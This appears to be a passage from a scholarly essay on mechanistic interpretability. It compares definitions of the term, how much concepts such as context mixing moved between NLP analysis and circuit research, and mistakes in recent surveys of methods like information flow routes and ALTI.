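Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021, comparing it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of the term. The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural meaning is research from a community that formed largely around concerns about AI safety, and the broad cultural meaning includes all interpretability research.

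This is how the first three definitions apply to some of the methods described earlier:

| Work | Finds causes inside the model by intervention | Describes the model's internals | Comes from the mechanistic community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | No, it changes only the input | No | No |
| ALTI | No | Yes | No |
| Information flow routes | No | Yes | No |
| Value Zeroing | Yes, within one layer | Yes | No |
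| Indirect object circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Value Zeroing therefore meets the strict technical definition of "mechanistic", although it comes from NLP. Information flow routes meet only the broad technical definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe class both the routes paper and the Primer as work by NLP researchers inspired by the circuit approach.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet it, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "A B A B A" as a repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B".

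The cultural definition is also hard to apply. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' background and professional network. They cite the greater-than paper as mechanistic work, although Hanna was based at an NLP group in Amsterdam. They also describe a 2022 guide in which Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the mechanistic community, avoided a strict definition and said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues that he credited for the technique.

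Researchers also had practical reasons to adopt the label. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that students were especially keen to work on it. Some NLP researchers began to use the term to show that they were part of the same conversation.

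Kowalska and Kwaśnicka defend mechanistic interpretability as a distinctive research programme. They define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They draw on the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who hold that a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

This standard is useful for comparing a route with a circuit. A route identifies parts and some of their connections. Wang and colleagues also described what each group of heads in the indirect object circuit does, which a list of shares cannot show, however accurate it is.

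Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, however, divide mechanistic methods into observation and intervention, and count tracing the flow of information as observation, so routes would qualify even without interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Saphra co-wrote, is stricter and requires a mechanistic analysis both to examine the model's internals and to use interventions to support causal claims. Under that definition, routes would count only as a source of hypotheses to test. Yet a later definition in the same survey mentions only the study of internal computations, so even an attempt to make the term more precise has not produced one stable meaning.

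Other recent works divide the two traditions differently. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "mechanistic explanation" for a global explanation, one that covers the whole model's behaviour. Neither a route for a single sentence nor a circuit for a single task would meet that definition. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists attribution and mechanistic interpretability as separate directions, although circuit researchers routinely use edge attribution patching.

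This makes the field's size hard to measure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability", up from 3 in 2022, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The count of 23 leaves out much relevant work, because many authors do not use the term and many others publish on blogs and forums. Broader searches return unrelated papers on mechanisms in medicine and biology.

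### Did NLP analysis add concepts, or only names?

The claim that NLP analysis contributed concepts to mechanistic interpretability is true only if NLP researchers had the ideas first, the ideas differed from those circuit researchers already had, and circuit researchers adopted them.

The evidence that NLP researchers were often first is strong. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to earlier work on attention heads, individual neurons, probes and causal interventions. They also note that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and so omit most of this work.

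Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also say that probing existed long before the mechanistic community adopted it. Their list of eleven milestones includes two studies from 2020 that applied causal mediation and causal abstraction to language models, almost certainly the patching papers by Vig and Geiger. So the critics and the defenders of a separate programme largely agree on this point.

Some methods that were new to NLP had precedents in other fields, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares circuit discovery to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata, which are simple formal machines, from recurrent networks. It also traces sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding. Causal mediation came from causal inference, and NLP researchers later applied it to language models.

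We have to compare the terms one by one to tell whether the ideas were different. A positional head that attends to the previous token has the same role as a previous token head, so circuit researchers mostly renamed it. But they also found what these heads do in induction circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this went beyond earlier descriptions of individual heads because it explained how two heads work together.

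Contrastive explanations and logit differences are also nearly the same idea, since both subtract one output's score from another's. They differ in whether the researcher attributes the result to input words or to model components. The connection is useful, but it is hard to say that only one tradition had the concept of this subtraction.

Context mixing has a better claim to being a separate concept. Elhage and colleagues used only the weights to calculate how strongly one head's output could feed into another head, so their result is the same for every sentence. A context-mixing score depends on the input, which makes it a new quantity even if one disputes ALTI's formula for it.

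The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility also gives researchers a reason to test an explanation even when it looks sensible, for example when the words associated with a head all concern computer code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* criticizes researchers for still often validating interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests.

The evidence that circuit researchers learned these ideas from NLP is weaker. NLP researchers complained publicly that the mechanistic community kept reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov objected in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year when researchers reinvent probing. These complaints support the claim that NLP had the ideas first, but they also suggest that circuit researchers rediscovered the ideas without reading the earlier work.

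Saphra and Wiegreffe give several reasons for the separation. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some members of the wider alignment community opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. The Association for Computational Linguistics' preprint rules, since relaxed, also discouraged newcomers from submitting to its conferences.

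The integrated gradients in EAP-IG and the learned masks in DiscoGP are among the clearer cases of transfer from attribution to circuits. But integrated gradients did not originate in NLP, and the Edge Pruning paper does not cite the Amsterdam group's work on masks. The claim therefore holds best for particular concepts, especially context mixing and the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, but not for the vocabulary as a whole or for the idea of explaining a behaviour by how several components work together.

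### The terms in recent surveys

The terms from circuit research have spread further in recent surveys. Zhang and colleagues use "residual stream", "induction head" and "superposition" with little defense, as do Sawant and Krejčí (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. When these surveys introduce attention, they say it lets tokens "contextualize information" or moves information between words, but they don't use "context mixing", the NLP term for the same idea.

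Zhang and colleagues also link previous token heads to work from 2022 and later. They cite the 2019 translation study by Voita and colleagues, but for the more general point that attention heads direct information. A reader could easily conclude that the previous-token role came from circuit research.

Sawant and Krejčí cover information flow routes in a separate section, after ACDC and edge attribution patching. They call the method "the ALTI algorithm", which confuses the 2022 attribution method with the 2024 graph method that reuses its formula.

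The mistake matters because ALTI did well in tests that deleted words from the input of text classifiers, while routes did poorly in MIB's tests of circuits. Anyone who looks up "the ALTI algorithm" to check whether routes are reliable will find results for another task.

Sawant and Krejčí also repeat several of Ferrando and Voita's claims without examining them. They say that traditional circuit discovery needs a new model run for every intervention and that routes are about a hundred times faster than existing algorithms such as ACDC, although they explain in the preceding section that edge attribution patching estimates the importance of every edge at once. They also present the comparison between years ending in "01" and "00" as evidence that patching is fragile, without considering that GPT-2 splits those years differently. This is partly because they followed guidelines for a scoping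 review, which maps the available methods, and did not formally assess the quality of individual studies.

### What came after the Primer

The Primer by Ferrando and colleagues changed little after the spring of 2024. Its file grew from 3,012 to 3,017 kilobytes between May and October, which suggests modest corrections. The Primer therefore predates both the MIB benchmark and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

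Much else has changed, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* shows. It covers methods up to mid-2026, including models trained with sparse weights to make their circuits easier to read, and language models trained to describe another model's internal vectors in words. It also has chapters on how mechanisms form during training and on tracing behaviour back to the training data. Zhang and colleagues focus more on changing models, and organise over 200 papers around locating a component, steering it and improving the model.

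Like the methods in the Primer, most circuit-discovery methods in newer work explain only why a model chose one particular token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still difficult to identify and summarise the computations behind behaviour that develops over many generated tokens.
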